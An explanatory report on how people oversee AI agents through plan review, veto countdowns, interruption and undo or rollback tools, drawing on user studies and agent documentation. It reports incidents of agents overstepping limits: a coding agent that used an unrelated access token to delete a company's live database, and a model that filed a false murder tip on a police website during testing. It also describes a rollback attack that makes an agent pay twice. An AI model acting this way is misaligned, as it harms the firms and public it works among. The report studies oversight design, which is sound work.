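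A schedule that minimises time could therefore be dangerous in the price list example. If the agent were 99% reliable, the model's schedule would have only one check, at the end, and if sending counted as the last step, that check would come after the email had been sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The manager would then always see the email before it was sent, and the model could be used to decide whether she should also check the customer list or the draft earlier.

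### Reviewing a plan

People review some parts of an agent's work more closely than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Awareness of danger didn't seem to help, since developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of seven types of action.

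One option is to have people review the agent's plan before any work starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't mean they can spot a harmful one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Involving people in planning and execution helped fix flawed plans and mistakes along the way, but it could also make a good plan worse. Being involved took considerable mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. It also didn't help them judge when to trust the result, possibly because a wrong plan can sound plausible.

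Even a sound plan would not protect the supplier prices. The manager wants the agent to "find the new price list, attach it and email the customers", but the agent makes its mistake when it picks the file, so she would have to review that step too.

### Reviewing finished work

A trace is a record of what an agent did, often with screenshots and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked an agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

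The second study compared three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. However, the study tested each kind of summary on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

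The third study was better controlled. It compared an ordinary trace with a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of only two answers out of 48.

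That difference of two answers seems to come from people rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more wrong ones. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a moderate improvement or decline in detection, but it gives no sign that reviewing faster helped people catch mistakes.

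### Choosing between options

An agent can also ask the person to choose between options instead of asking for approval. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when a user's instructions leave a choice open. If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and several cost the same, the agent describes the differences and lets the user pick one.

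Ten people used Morae and two other agents. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with OpenAI's Operator. They also completed more tasks (5.5 compared with 3.9) but took longer on each one (129 seconds compared with 87). The study is small, and it measured whether people got what they wanted, not whether they stopped harmful actions.

Still, a choice would suit the price list well. The agent could ask, "Which file should I attach, the customer version or the internal version with supplier costs?" The manager would then see the important difference, and even if she clicked out of habit, she might pick the right file. She might also feel more responsible for the result, since the drone overseers with two options felt more responsible for a crash than those with only one.

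The agent would first have to detect that there was a choice to make. If it is confident that it has found the right price list, it won't ask which one the manager meant. In a test on 256 tasks, Morae paused at the right moment in about 70% of the cases that needed a pause, and about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or mistimed.

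## Do people stop harmful actions within a veto window?

People who are watching the screen and have plenty of time seem to stop about as many errors with a veto window as with active approval. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) found that 24 students corrected a computer's mistakes equally well under both designs. This similarity does not extend to short windows or busy people, and someone who is away stops no errors. The experiments used simulated drones, not AI agents, although a few coding agents now have countdowns.

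### From the notice to the "Stop" button

To keep the supplier prices inside the firm, the manager has to see the notice, work out what the email would do, decide that it shouldn't go, and press "Stop". Suppose these steps take her an average of 25, 20, 10 and 5 seconds, or 60 seconds in total. She will sometimes be much faster, and sometimes slower, such as when she is on the phone.

A simple way to model this is to assume that the total time follows an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones are rare. If the average time is *t* and the window lasts *w*, the chance that she finishes before the countdown does is:

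$$P(\text{in time}) = 1 - e^{-w/t}$$

If she needs 60 seconds on average, a 30-second window is long enough in 39% of cases, a one-minute window in 63% and a three-minute window in 95%. Each extra 42 seconds halves the share of cases in which she runs out of time, and a window of about four and a half minutes is long enough in 99% of cases. The window also delays every harmless email for its full length, unless she releases the email early.

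The exponential distribution overestimates how often short windows are long enough, because it assumes that people sometimes finish almost instantly. Opening a spreadsheet and finding a column takes more than two seconds. If 20 seconds of the 60-second average are unavoidable and only the other 40 vary, a 30-second window is long enough in just 22% of cases, a three-minute window is long enough in 98%, and a window of less than 20 seconds is never long enough.

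She also has to judge the email correctly. The experiment that compared four versions of an approval request gives some idea of how time and judgment interact. People took a median of 16 seconds and refused 45% of harmful requests with the short description, compared with 33 seconds and 76% with the ledger. Here is roughly what would happen if the same people had faced a countdown, assuming exponential times and that anyone who runs out of time lets the action through:

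| Length of window | Harmful actions stopped with the description | Harmful actions stopped with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 33% | 35% |
| 1 minute | 42% | 54% |
| 3 minutes | 45% | 74% |

A 30-second countdown removes almost all of the better request's advantage, because people don't have time to read it. With three minutes, most of the advantage returns. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, including that harmful requests take no longer to judge than harmless ones. But a firm that improves its requests without lengthening its countdowns may gain little.

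A "Hold" button would help more than a slightly longer window. The manager would only have to notice the countdown in time, and could then take as long as she liked to read the spreadsheet. If noticing takes 25 seconds on average, she would press "Hold" within a 30-second window in 70% of cases, compared with the 39% in which she could finish the whole job. Once she pressed it, the email would be sent only if she approved it, as under active approval.

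If she is at lunch for half of the countdowns, every percentage above falls by half.

### Why silence tends to win

Even people who have time to object often don't. Studies of many kinds of decisions have found that people tend to keep the default, and a natural experiment with car insurance is among the best known. In the early 1990s, drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between an expensive policy with the full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper one that limited that right. New Jersey drivers got the cheaper policy by default, while Pennsylvania drivers got the expensive one. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993 that only about 20% of New Jersey drivers switched to the expensive policy and about 25% of Pennsylvania drivers switched to the cheaper one.

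Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways. But Johnson and Daniel Goldstein also found a large effect in a 2003 online experiment, in which they asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. When there was no default and people had to answer, 79% agreed.

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people stick with defaults. Changing the default takes effort, even if it is only a click. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may become attached to it, so giving it up feels like a loss.

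Effort clearly applies to a veto window, because pressing "Stop" is easy but leaves the manager with a mailing to fix. Implied endorsement probably applies too, since the agent appears to have decided that it is sending the right file, and the firm appears to trust the agent. Attachment is harder to predict. The manager may already think of the mailing as settled, or she may think of the email as unsent and be wary of letting it go out.

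Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if half of people would choose an option when they had to ask for it, about three quarters would end up with it when it was the default. The effect varied a lot between studies and was larger when the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo.

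The true average may be smaller, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed about 200 studies of "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04, which could well be zero. But the studies covered many kinds of nudges, including reminders and labels as well as defaults, and the evidence was inconclusive for the group that includes defaults. Publication bias is also unlikely to explain what happened in New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

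A driver can reasonably want either insurance policy, but sending out supplier prices is plainly a mistake. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who named status quo bias in 1988, found that it was weaker when people had a strong preference. A manager who has seen the supplier column probably has a strong preference against sending it out.

The greater danger is that the manager isn't sure what she has seen. In 2010, Stephen Fleming and colleagues tested how people respond to a default when a decision is difficult. They had 16 people judge whether a tennis ball had landed in or out, with one answer set as the default on each trial. People accepted the default by continuing to hold down a key, and rejected it by letting go and pressing another. They leaned toward the default when the call was hard, and made more errors when they accepted it. Holding down a key is quite similar to letting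 a countdown run, so a manager who half suspects that something is wrong with an attachment may be the one most likely to let it be sent.

Default effects don't always appear under a countdown. Gärtner and Sandberg found no reliable effect with a 40-second timer, though their participants had little else to do.

### A 30-second veto before firing

Cummings and Mitchell tested four versions of their drone simulation. One gave operators a veto window of up to 30 seconds. In the other three, operators armed and fired every weapon themselves, using a table of times, a coloured timeline, or a timeline with advice about the schedule. The twelve participants, three per version, were a mix of students and military personnel.

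In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), commanders cancelled some targets during the mission, and a red message and a sound announced each cancellation. An operator with a veto window then had to remember the message and match it to the right countdown, possibly several minutes later. Each person completed a calm session with two cancelled targets and a busy one with three, though some operators did not send a drone to every cancelled target.

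The operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busy sessions. The group with the veto window made more of these errors than the two groups with a timeline and manual firing, but the differences between the four groups could easily be chance (p = 0.878). With three people per group and so few errors, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, meaning that operators trusted the computer and didn't look for evidence that it was wrong. But the operators with the plain table fired every weapon themselves and also did worse than the two timeline groups, so a computer's decision to fire can't explain their results.

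Overload may explain the pattern better. The group with the table and the group with the veto window were also the slowest to answer their commanders' questions, which suggests that they had less attention to spare. The table was hard to read, and Mitchell and colleagues think the veto group's operators had to work harder to keep track of a mission they weren't carrying out. If so, a veto window saves less attention than it seems to, although groups of three are too small to settle this.

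The veto group scored highest on awareness of what was currently happening, which seems to contradict this. The published article says these scores came from questions that the operators answered during the mission. The longer report by Mitchell and colleagues says that the answers turned out to be unreliable, so the scores came from observers' ratings instead. Those ratings took into account how long drones sat at their targets because the operator had forgotten about them. A computer that fires by itself rarely leaves a drone waiting, so the veto group could have scored well without paying closer attention.

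The veto group also had the highest average overall mission score, though in the busy sessions it reliably outscored only the group that received scheduling advice. Similarly, a firm that judged its agent by how many mailings went out on time might be satisfied with a veto window and discover only later that some mailings had the wrong attachments.

### Comparisons of consent and exception

Cummings and Mitchell did not test a version in which the computer proposed a shot and the operator approved it, so we can't tell from their experiment whether active approval would have done better. Heath Ruff and colleagues compared management by consent and management by exception more directly, in two experiments with up to four simulated drones. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) report in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that consent had clear advantages over both exception and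 manual control in the 2002 experiment.

Cummings and Mitchell write that the 2004 experiment found no difference, but Reynolds writes that exception led to a higher workload and poorer performance.

Reynolds's own experiment is the cleanest test of a timed veto against approval, because everyone used both and the task was otherwise the same:

1. A simulated drone takes 15 pictures of vehicles along its route.
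2. Software marks the vehicles that it considers threats. It is designed to be right 80% of the time.
3. Under consent, the picture waits until the student accepts or rejects the software's choice, after correcting it if necessary.
4. Under exception, the computer processes the picture after 15 seconds unless the student does so first. A hold button restarts the 15 seconds.

The students also had to deal with intruding aircraft and a warning light. They handled 95.5% of pictures correctly under consent and 95.6% under exception. The variation in the data implies a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the designs can't have differed much in overall accuracy. Somebody who let everything through would have scored about 80%, so the students corrected most of the software's mistakes under both designs.

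The students also needed less than four seconds per picture on average, about a quarter of the 15-second window. By the timing formula, a window that long should be enough in about 98% of cases. Threats differed from other vehicles in colour, which made mistakes easy to spot, and the pictures were the students' main task. The manager, by contrast, has other work, and the column she needs to see is inside a file. Reynolds's result is therefore good evidence that a veto window needn't be worse than approval for an attentive person with an easy judgment to make, but it is weak evidence about anyone else.

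Not vetoing an action can also be the safer choice. In Kenny and Fern's *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, six licensed pilots flew a simulated drone through busy airspace. When another aircraft came too close, the pilot received an alert to climb or descend. In one condition, the pilot could accept or reject the manoeuvre, and the computer carried it out if the pilot did neither within five seconds. The drone followed 90% of the alerts correctly in this condition, compared with 74% and 64% in two conditions where the pilots had to enter the new altitude themselves.

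The computer in Kenny and Fern's experiment always proposed the right manoeuvre, so the pilots never had a harmful one to veto. The experiment also had no condition in which the manoeuvre waited for approval. It shows why a designer might want automation to go ahead without an answer when waiting is dangerous, but it can't show whether pilots would have caught a bad instruction in five seconds.

Their data can be used to check the timing formula. The pilots responded to 96% of the alerts within the five-second window, in an average of 3.45 seconds. If their times had followed an exponential distribution cut off at five seconds, the average would have been below 2.5 seconds, because short times would have outnumbered long ones. The pilots must have been slow to start and then fairly consistent, which fits the version of the model with an unavoidable minimum time. For a task like theirs, a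 two-second window would be nearly useless, while five seconds would be nearly sufficient. The manager's task has the same kind of threshold, but at a much longer window.

### Countdowns in current agents

Some coding agents already go ahead if the user doesn't respond before a countdown ends. Their documentation describes these countdowns for plans and questions, not for individual actions like sending an email or deleting a file.

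Cognition's *Interactive Planning* describes the most explicit veto window. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks through a project and proposes a plan, then by default waits 30 seconds for feedback before starting work. Users can change this in the settings, or click "Wait for my approval", which turns the veto window into active approval.

Devin's plans can include code excerpts and links to their sources. If checking such a plan took three minutes on average, then by the timing formula people would finish within 30 seconds only 15% of the time. But they don't have to finish by then, because the approval button works like a "Hold" button. In practice, they only have to decide within 30 seconds whether the plan deserves a proper look, which is reasonable if they are at the screen when it appears.

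Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that its coding agent, Jules, normally waits for the user to click a button approving its plan, but if the user goes to another page, Jules eventually approves the plan itself when a timer runs out. Google doesn't give the length of the timer and presents the feature as a convenience, since there is "no need to babysit". This is a weak form of oversight, because people who have left the page are the least likely to notice a bad plan. The damage is limited because Jules does each task in a fresh virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software, according to Google's *FAQ*.

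Other countdowns begin when the agent asks the user a question. In July 2025, Roo Code (2025) introduced a timer that lets its coding agent continue without an answer. Gamecraft's *auto approve* describes a similar feature. The agent picks its own first suggestion after 60 seconds, or after a time the user sets between 1 and 300 seconds, and shows the countdown on that suggestion. If nobody replies, the agent uses its own guess in place of the information it needed from the user.

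One version of Roo Code's command-line tool did this after 60 seconds and also approved all of the agent's actions by default. For someone who kept those settings, the agent might have paused only when it asked a question.

Two changes from December 2025 show how such countdowns fail in practice. Roo Code (2025) made the countdown harder to miss, and fixed an error that could let the timer run out and the agent go ahead after the user had started typing a reply. Any veto window should stop counting as soon as the person starts to respond.

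A timeout that counts as "no" can also go wrong. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a bug report about the coding tool Cursor, a user describes asking for a plan first and then switching to another task. The agent asked for permission to start planning, got no answer, and treated the silence as a refusal to plan. The user received no notification and lost the safeguard of a plan. This is a single complaint, but it shows that refusal is a safe default only if the refused action is the risky one.

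### Interrupting an agent at work

A user can also let an agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, which is a kind of veto without a notice or a fixed deadline. Experienced Claude Code users rely more on this form of supervision and approve fewer individual actions, according to the Anthropic report that The Decoder summarised.

The original, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives the reasons for 500,000 of the interruptions, as classified by a model. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help already (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Preventing harm isn't among these reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented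 it. The figures mostly describe people steering the agent's work, and don't show how often they would catch a dangerous command.

Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but interruptions could also increase without users paying more attention. Someone who approves every action can object by rejecting a request, and so has little need to interrupt. Without those requests, interrupting is the only way to object, so the same number of objections could produce more interruptions.

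The most experienced users are also unusual. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning. Defaults probably matter too, because Claude Code required manual approval at the time unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, so a new user who lets the agent run may just have left the settings alone.

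A veto window guarantees people a minimum amount of time to stop an action before it happens, while interrupting a running agent may come too late. A user who sees an agent delete a file may interrupt it five seconds later, but that prevents only the agent's next actions. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds and can contain many actions. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. Few people will watch a screen for that long in case something goes wrong.

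Sometimes the agent stops itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses don't require anyone to be watching, but they happen only when the agent recognises that it should ask.

People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. In data from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work. A model made these estimates from one action at a time, so they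 would miss any later review by the companies.

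## Can undo replace prior approval?

Undo can replace prior approval if somebody will notice the mistake soon and its effects stay in systems that the user or the firm controls, such as a shared folder. It can't replace approval for most emails and disclosures, because nobody can make the recipients forget what they have read, and it is unreliable for payments. Developers have built several rollback tools for AI agents since 2024, but many help an agent recover from its own failed attempts and do not help a person who disagrees with what the agent did.

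### Four kinds of undo

The simplest kind of undo is an inverse operation, a second action that cancels the first. If the agent moves a file to the wrong folder, the inverse operation moves it back. But the software needs a record of exactly what to restore, such as the original $14 if the agent changed a price from $14 to $12.

Restoring a snapshot undoes an agent's changes without anyone having to work out how to reverse each one. For example, the software saves a copy of the whole price database at 1:59, the agent changes 300 prices at 2:00, and the manager restores the copy at 2:30. But if a colleague corrected ten other prices at 2:10, restoring the copy erases those corrections too.

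A compensating action makes up for an effect that can't be cancelled. Suppose a firm's agent pays a supplier's $4,000 invoice twice. The supplier can refund the second payment, but the firm may lose a bank fee and go a week without the money. The firm's accounts will still show both the second payment and the refund.

The last kind, delayed release, is how the "undo send" button in an email program usually works:

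1. The agent sends the price list at 2:00:00. The screen shows "Message sent" and an "Undo" button.
2. The mail program holds the message for 30 seconds.
3. If the manager presses "Undo" within that time, the message goes back to her drafts.
4. If she doesn't, the message leaves for the customers and the button disappears.

This is a veto window, and the label "Message sent" may make it worse than an open countdown because it suggests that the matter is closed. With "Sending in 30 seconds", she would see that she still has a decision to make.

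### GoEX

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for checking an agent's actions after they have run. They argue that people struggle to understand the code an agent proposes to run but can often see whether the result is right. They concede that for some tasks, such as an audit report, it may be better to check how the agent did the work.

GoEX is a program that runs an agent's actions and tries to make them reversible. When the agent uses an online service, such as the workplace chat program Slack, GoEX works roughly like this:

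1. It gives the agent access only to the service that the user's request calls for, and runs the action in an isolated container.
2. If the user wants to reverse the action, GoEX looks for a matching undo action in a table.
3. If the table has none, a language model writes one.
4. GoEX records whether the undo worked, so that it can use this information next time.

Patil and colleagues admit that an undo written by a model is not guaranteed to work. They aim for the model to be wrong "at most once" about each kind of action, but even one mistake is too many if the action deletes a firm's customer records. Developers can fill the table in advance with undo actions they know work. Even an obvious pair needs care, because deleting a message reverses sending one only if the software deletes the right number of messages.

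For files and databases, GoEX can also test an undo beforehand. It runs the action and then the undo on a copy of the files, or on a small imitation of the database, and checks whether everything is back as it was. But the model writes both the undo and the test, so it could overlook the same thing in each.

The more dependable option uses existing programming tools. GoEX keeps old versions of files with Git, a standard program for tracking changes. For databases, it leaves a change unfinished until the user either commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the change can be reversed, but it slows the database down and may keep other users waiting. It is also a form of active approval, because the change becomes permanent only if the user commits it, although the user is approving the result of an action instead of a proposal.

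Some actions can't be undone, and Patil and colleagues give sending an email as an example. For these they suggest "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can do, for example by letting it read emails but not send any. This wouldn't have helped with the price list, because the agent needed permission to send the mailing the manager had asked for.

GoEX is a design with a working prototype, but Patil and colleagues don't report how often its undo actions succeeded or how often people noticed that they needed to undo something. Results can also be hard to check. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people review an agent's finished work, the reviewers caught only about half of the wrong answers.

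### Rollback tools since GoEX

An agent that keeps working after a rollback needs its memory to match the restored files. If the files return to their state at 1:59 but the agent still remembers changing the prices, it may continue as if that job were done. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context, meaning the record of the task that the model works from, together with its environment. It also keeps some information from the abandoned attempt so the agent doesn't just repeat it. Earlier systems were narrower; one, for example, handled only web browsing, and another restored files and running programs but not the agent's context.

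In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent decides when to return to an earlier state. Its instructions are to call a rollback tool when, for example, it is repeating itself without progress or no longer believes an assumption it relied on. It must give a reason, and it keeps a lesson from the failed attempt after the rollback. This may well help an agent that is stuck, but the agent in the price list example believes it attached the right file, so it has no reason to call the tool.

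Other developers have borrowed the transaction from databases, where it means a group of changes that either all take effect or all don't. Under the definition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent's work becomes final only if it meets the conditions of the task and breaks no rules about what must stay true. Otherwise the system rolls back the effects or compensates for them. This works only if somebody has written the right rules. A mailing that reaches all 200 customers with a price list showing supplier costs could pass every check unless a rule forbids sending those costs out.

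*Cordon* (2026) checks the effects of an agent's tools together, before they become permanent or visible to outsiders. This is a form of delayed release, although software does the checking. Its evaluation used 45 risky workflows but only five cases of rollback. Five cases can show that the mechanism works as designed, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it would help a real user.

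A snapshot of the firm's own computers doesn't include the customers' inboxes. Planarian, a system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), tries to cover both. It takes a snapshot of local files and, for everything the agent did elsewhere, keeps a list of compensating actions to carry out during a rollback. This works only if such actions exist and succeed. The paper also stresses that permission and reversibility are separate guarantees. For example, allowing an agent to send emails doesn't make them any easier to take back.

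### When a rollback causes harm

Rolling back can make things worse if the agent then repeats an action that had already taken effect. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose an agent pays Bob and then asks his computer to confirm receipt. Bob sends a malformed response that crashes the agent. If the system restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the payment, the agent has no record of the payment and pays Bob again.

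It can also happen without an attacker. *ACRFence* collected reports of such problems in 12 programs for building or running agents. In Claude Code, users reported that tools ran again after an approval, so one approval could lead to two actions. In Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of other agents. Google warns in the documentation for its agent-building kit that rewinding can't undo effects outside the system.

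One remedy is to keep a record of irreversible actions where the rollback can't erase it. The restored agent could then check whether it had already made a payment before making it again. Some actions, such as setting a price to $12, are safe to repeat even without a record because doing them twice has the same result as doing them once.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In late April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company whose customers include car rental businesses. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a practice copy of the system. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a fix and found an access token in an unrelated file. In nine seconds, it used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company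 that hosted the database.

Railway did offer an undo, but it did not cover deletions made through its programming interface, the route this agent took and the one agents mostly use. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway kept the data for 48 hours when a person deleted a volume on its website, but deleted it immediately when a program sent the same command through the interface. Earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had told another customer that such a deletion was permanent.

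Crane alerted Railway within about ten minutes, but he couldn't undo the deletion himself. It had also affected the backups. SecureWorld reports that they were on the same volume and were deleted with it, while Abdelwahab says that the command made them look unavailable. Either way, Crane couldn't restore them, and the latest backup he could use was three months old. Railway later recovered all of the data. It also keeps off-site disaster backups that customers can't access.

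Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours, however they are requested, and also delays deleting the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets Railway's account as an admission of partial blame. The new delay would probably have let Crane recover his data quickly. However, 48 hours is enough only if somebody notices the loss in that time. A firm notices within minutes that its live database is gone, but nobody may look for a volume of old invoices until the next audit.

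A confirmation step might also have stopped the deletion, but only if a person had to answer it. If the interface had only required the word "DELETE", the agent could have typed it.

### Four conditions for doing without approval

The PocketOS case suggests what undo needs in order to replace prior approval. Somebody has to notice the harm, and notice it in time. The effects have to be fully reversible, and somebody with the authority to reverse them has to do it. The chance that a harmful action ends up fully undone is therefore a product of four probabilities:

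$$P(\text{undone}) = P(N) \times P(T \mid N) \times P(R \mid N, T) \times P(A \mid N, T, R)$$

Here *N* means that somebody notices the harmful action, *T* that they notice it in time, *R* that it can be fully reversed, and *A* that someone with the authority reverses it. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If all four are 90%, the chance of a full reversal is about 66%, so about a third of harmful actions would stand even though each condition is likely to hold.

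An undo that works two times out of three may still be better than approval. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the undo would outperform reviewers like them if the actions do little damage before they are reversed. It would do worse than the people shown the most informative version of the approval request, who refused 76% of harmful actions.

Because the probabilities multiply, one that is close to zero makes the others almost irrelevant. Even if the manager notices the leaked price list within a minute and has full authority over the firm's email, she can't make 200 customers forget what the firm pays its suppliers.

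### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. No user had asked for a tip, so there was no user waiting for the result who might have noticed the mistake.

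The police learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them. Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and to report it. An undo period as long as Railway's would have ended 79 days before Anthropic told the police. Anthropic also lacked the authority to remove the tip from the police's records by itself.

The website's records showed that the tip had been marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. But the tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, not because it could be undone. If detectives had followed it for two months, withdrawing it wouldn't have given them back their time or made up for the distress of a family given false hope.

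Someone asked to approve "submit a tip about a homicide" would probably have refused if they had read the request. But a test that runs on many random web pages would produce a lot of requests, and people stop reading those. Damage confinement fits this case better. The model could have been allowed to read pages but not to submit forms on real websites.

### What remains after a reversal

Even a prompt reversal can leave part of the harm in place:

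| What the agent did | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Moved files to the wrong folder | Move them back | Work that someone else did without the files |
| Entered wrong prices in the database | Restore a snapshot | Quotes that went out at the wrong prices, and the loss of later corrections |
| Paid an invoice twice | Ask for a refund | Fees, delay, and the full loss if the recipient has spent the money and can't repay it |
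| Emailed supplier costs to customers | Ask them to delete the file | Everything they read or copied |

Information is the hardest to take back, because people still know what they learned from a file after deleting it. A customer who has seen that the wholesaler pays $6 for something it sells at $14 can use that in the next negotiation, even after deleting the spreadsheet in good faith. The manager also has no way to check that all 200 customers deleted it.

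A payment is easier to reverse while the money is still in the account it was sent to. Once the recipient has passed it on, a refund depends on whether they have other money and are willing to repay it. An honest supplier that the firm works with every month will probably return a $4,000 overpayment, but a fraudster won't.

Mistakes inside the firm's own systems can spread too, because an agent keeps working while nobody is looking. Suppose it enters a wrong price at 2:00 p.m. and then writes one quote a minute based on that price. If the manager notices at 2:05, she has about 5 quotes to correct, but if she notices at 9:00 the next morning, she has about 1,140. Restoring the price takes a second in both cases. Agents therefore shorten the time in which undo is useful, even for changes that look reversible.

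A firm can extend the time in which an action can be undone by keeping its effects inside the firm's own systems for longer, for example by sending a link instead of an attachment. If the agent had saved the day's quotes as drafts until the evening, the manager could have corrected all of them before any customer saw one.

### Do people choose well when they can change their minds?

People like to keep their options open, but this doesn't always make them happier. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied photography students who chose which of their prints to keep. Students who could change their minds later liked their prints less than those who couldn't, though the students had expected this to make no difference. Further experiments found that the option interfered with how people usually come to be satisfied with a choice, and that most people wanted it anyway.

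Users may therefore ask for an undo button even if it doesn't serve them well. But when an action is harmful, their satisfaction is not the main concern, and some lingering doubt might even be useful. In 2011 experiments, Lottie Bullens and colleagues found that people who had made a reversible decision kept the options more active in their minds, which left less working memory for other things. In 2014 the same team reported that reversible decisions made people more cautious and less eager. A manager who keeps thinking about an email after it has gone out is more likely to realise that the attachment was wrong.

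However, the people in these experiments had made the choice themselves. With undo alone, the agent picks the file and the manager may not have thought about that choice, in which case she has no decision to reconsider. The findings apply better to someone who approves an action and knows that she can still reverse it.

### Does a safety net make people careless?

If people know that they can reverse a mistake, they may put less effort into preventing it. Research on whether other safety measures have a similar effect is mixed. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because their drivers took more risks. But when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws in 2003, they found no clear sign that belts made drivers more careless.

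Shop return policies are a closer comparison because they let people reverse a purchase. Narayan Janakiraman and colleagues pooled the research on them in 2016 and found that generous policies increased purchases more than they increased returns, so customers kept most of the extra purchases. Longer return periods were associated with fewer returns. One possible reason is that people put off a return when the deadline is far away and then get used to having the product.

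If this carries over to agents, a longer undo period could make the manager less likely to check an action. With 30 days to reverse it, she may put off the check and never get round to it. Customers have the product at home to remind them to return it, but nothing reminds her of a wrong entry in a database. They also know what they bought and whether they like it, so they have less to find out than she does.

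None of this research involved AI agents, but an experiment like Anthropic's could test the idea fairly easily. Researchers would show all testers the same series of approval requests, including one for a dangerous command, and tell half of them that they could undo any action for 48 hours. If that half approved the command more often than the others, adding undo would weaken prior approval. Undo could still be worth adding if enough of the testers who approved the command then reversed it.

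### Is failing to undo a second omission?

With undo alone, the manager's first real decision is what to do about the leak. If she learns of it and does nothing, she lets the harm continue, and she can't say she didn't know or had too little time. She might feel more responsible for not repairing the harm than for the harm itself.

If she also had a veto window, she could fail twice, first by letting the countdown finish and then by not writing to the customers. Whether people experience this as two failures or one probably depends on what they knew. A manager who missed the notice because she was at lunch may feel that her responsibility began when the first customer called.

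Other people seem to blame someone for failing to repair harm. In the game by Handfield and colleagues, people fined players for not restoring a victim's money, even though those players had not caused the loss. The manager started the agent, so she would probably get less sympathy than those players did.

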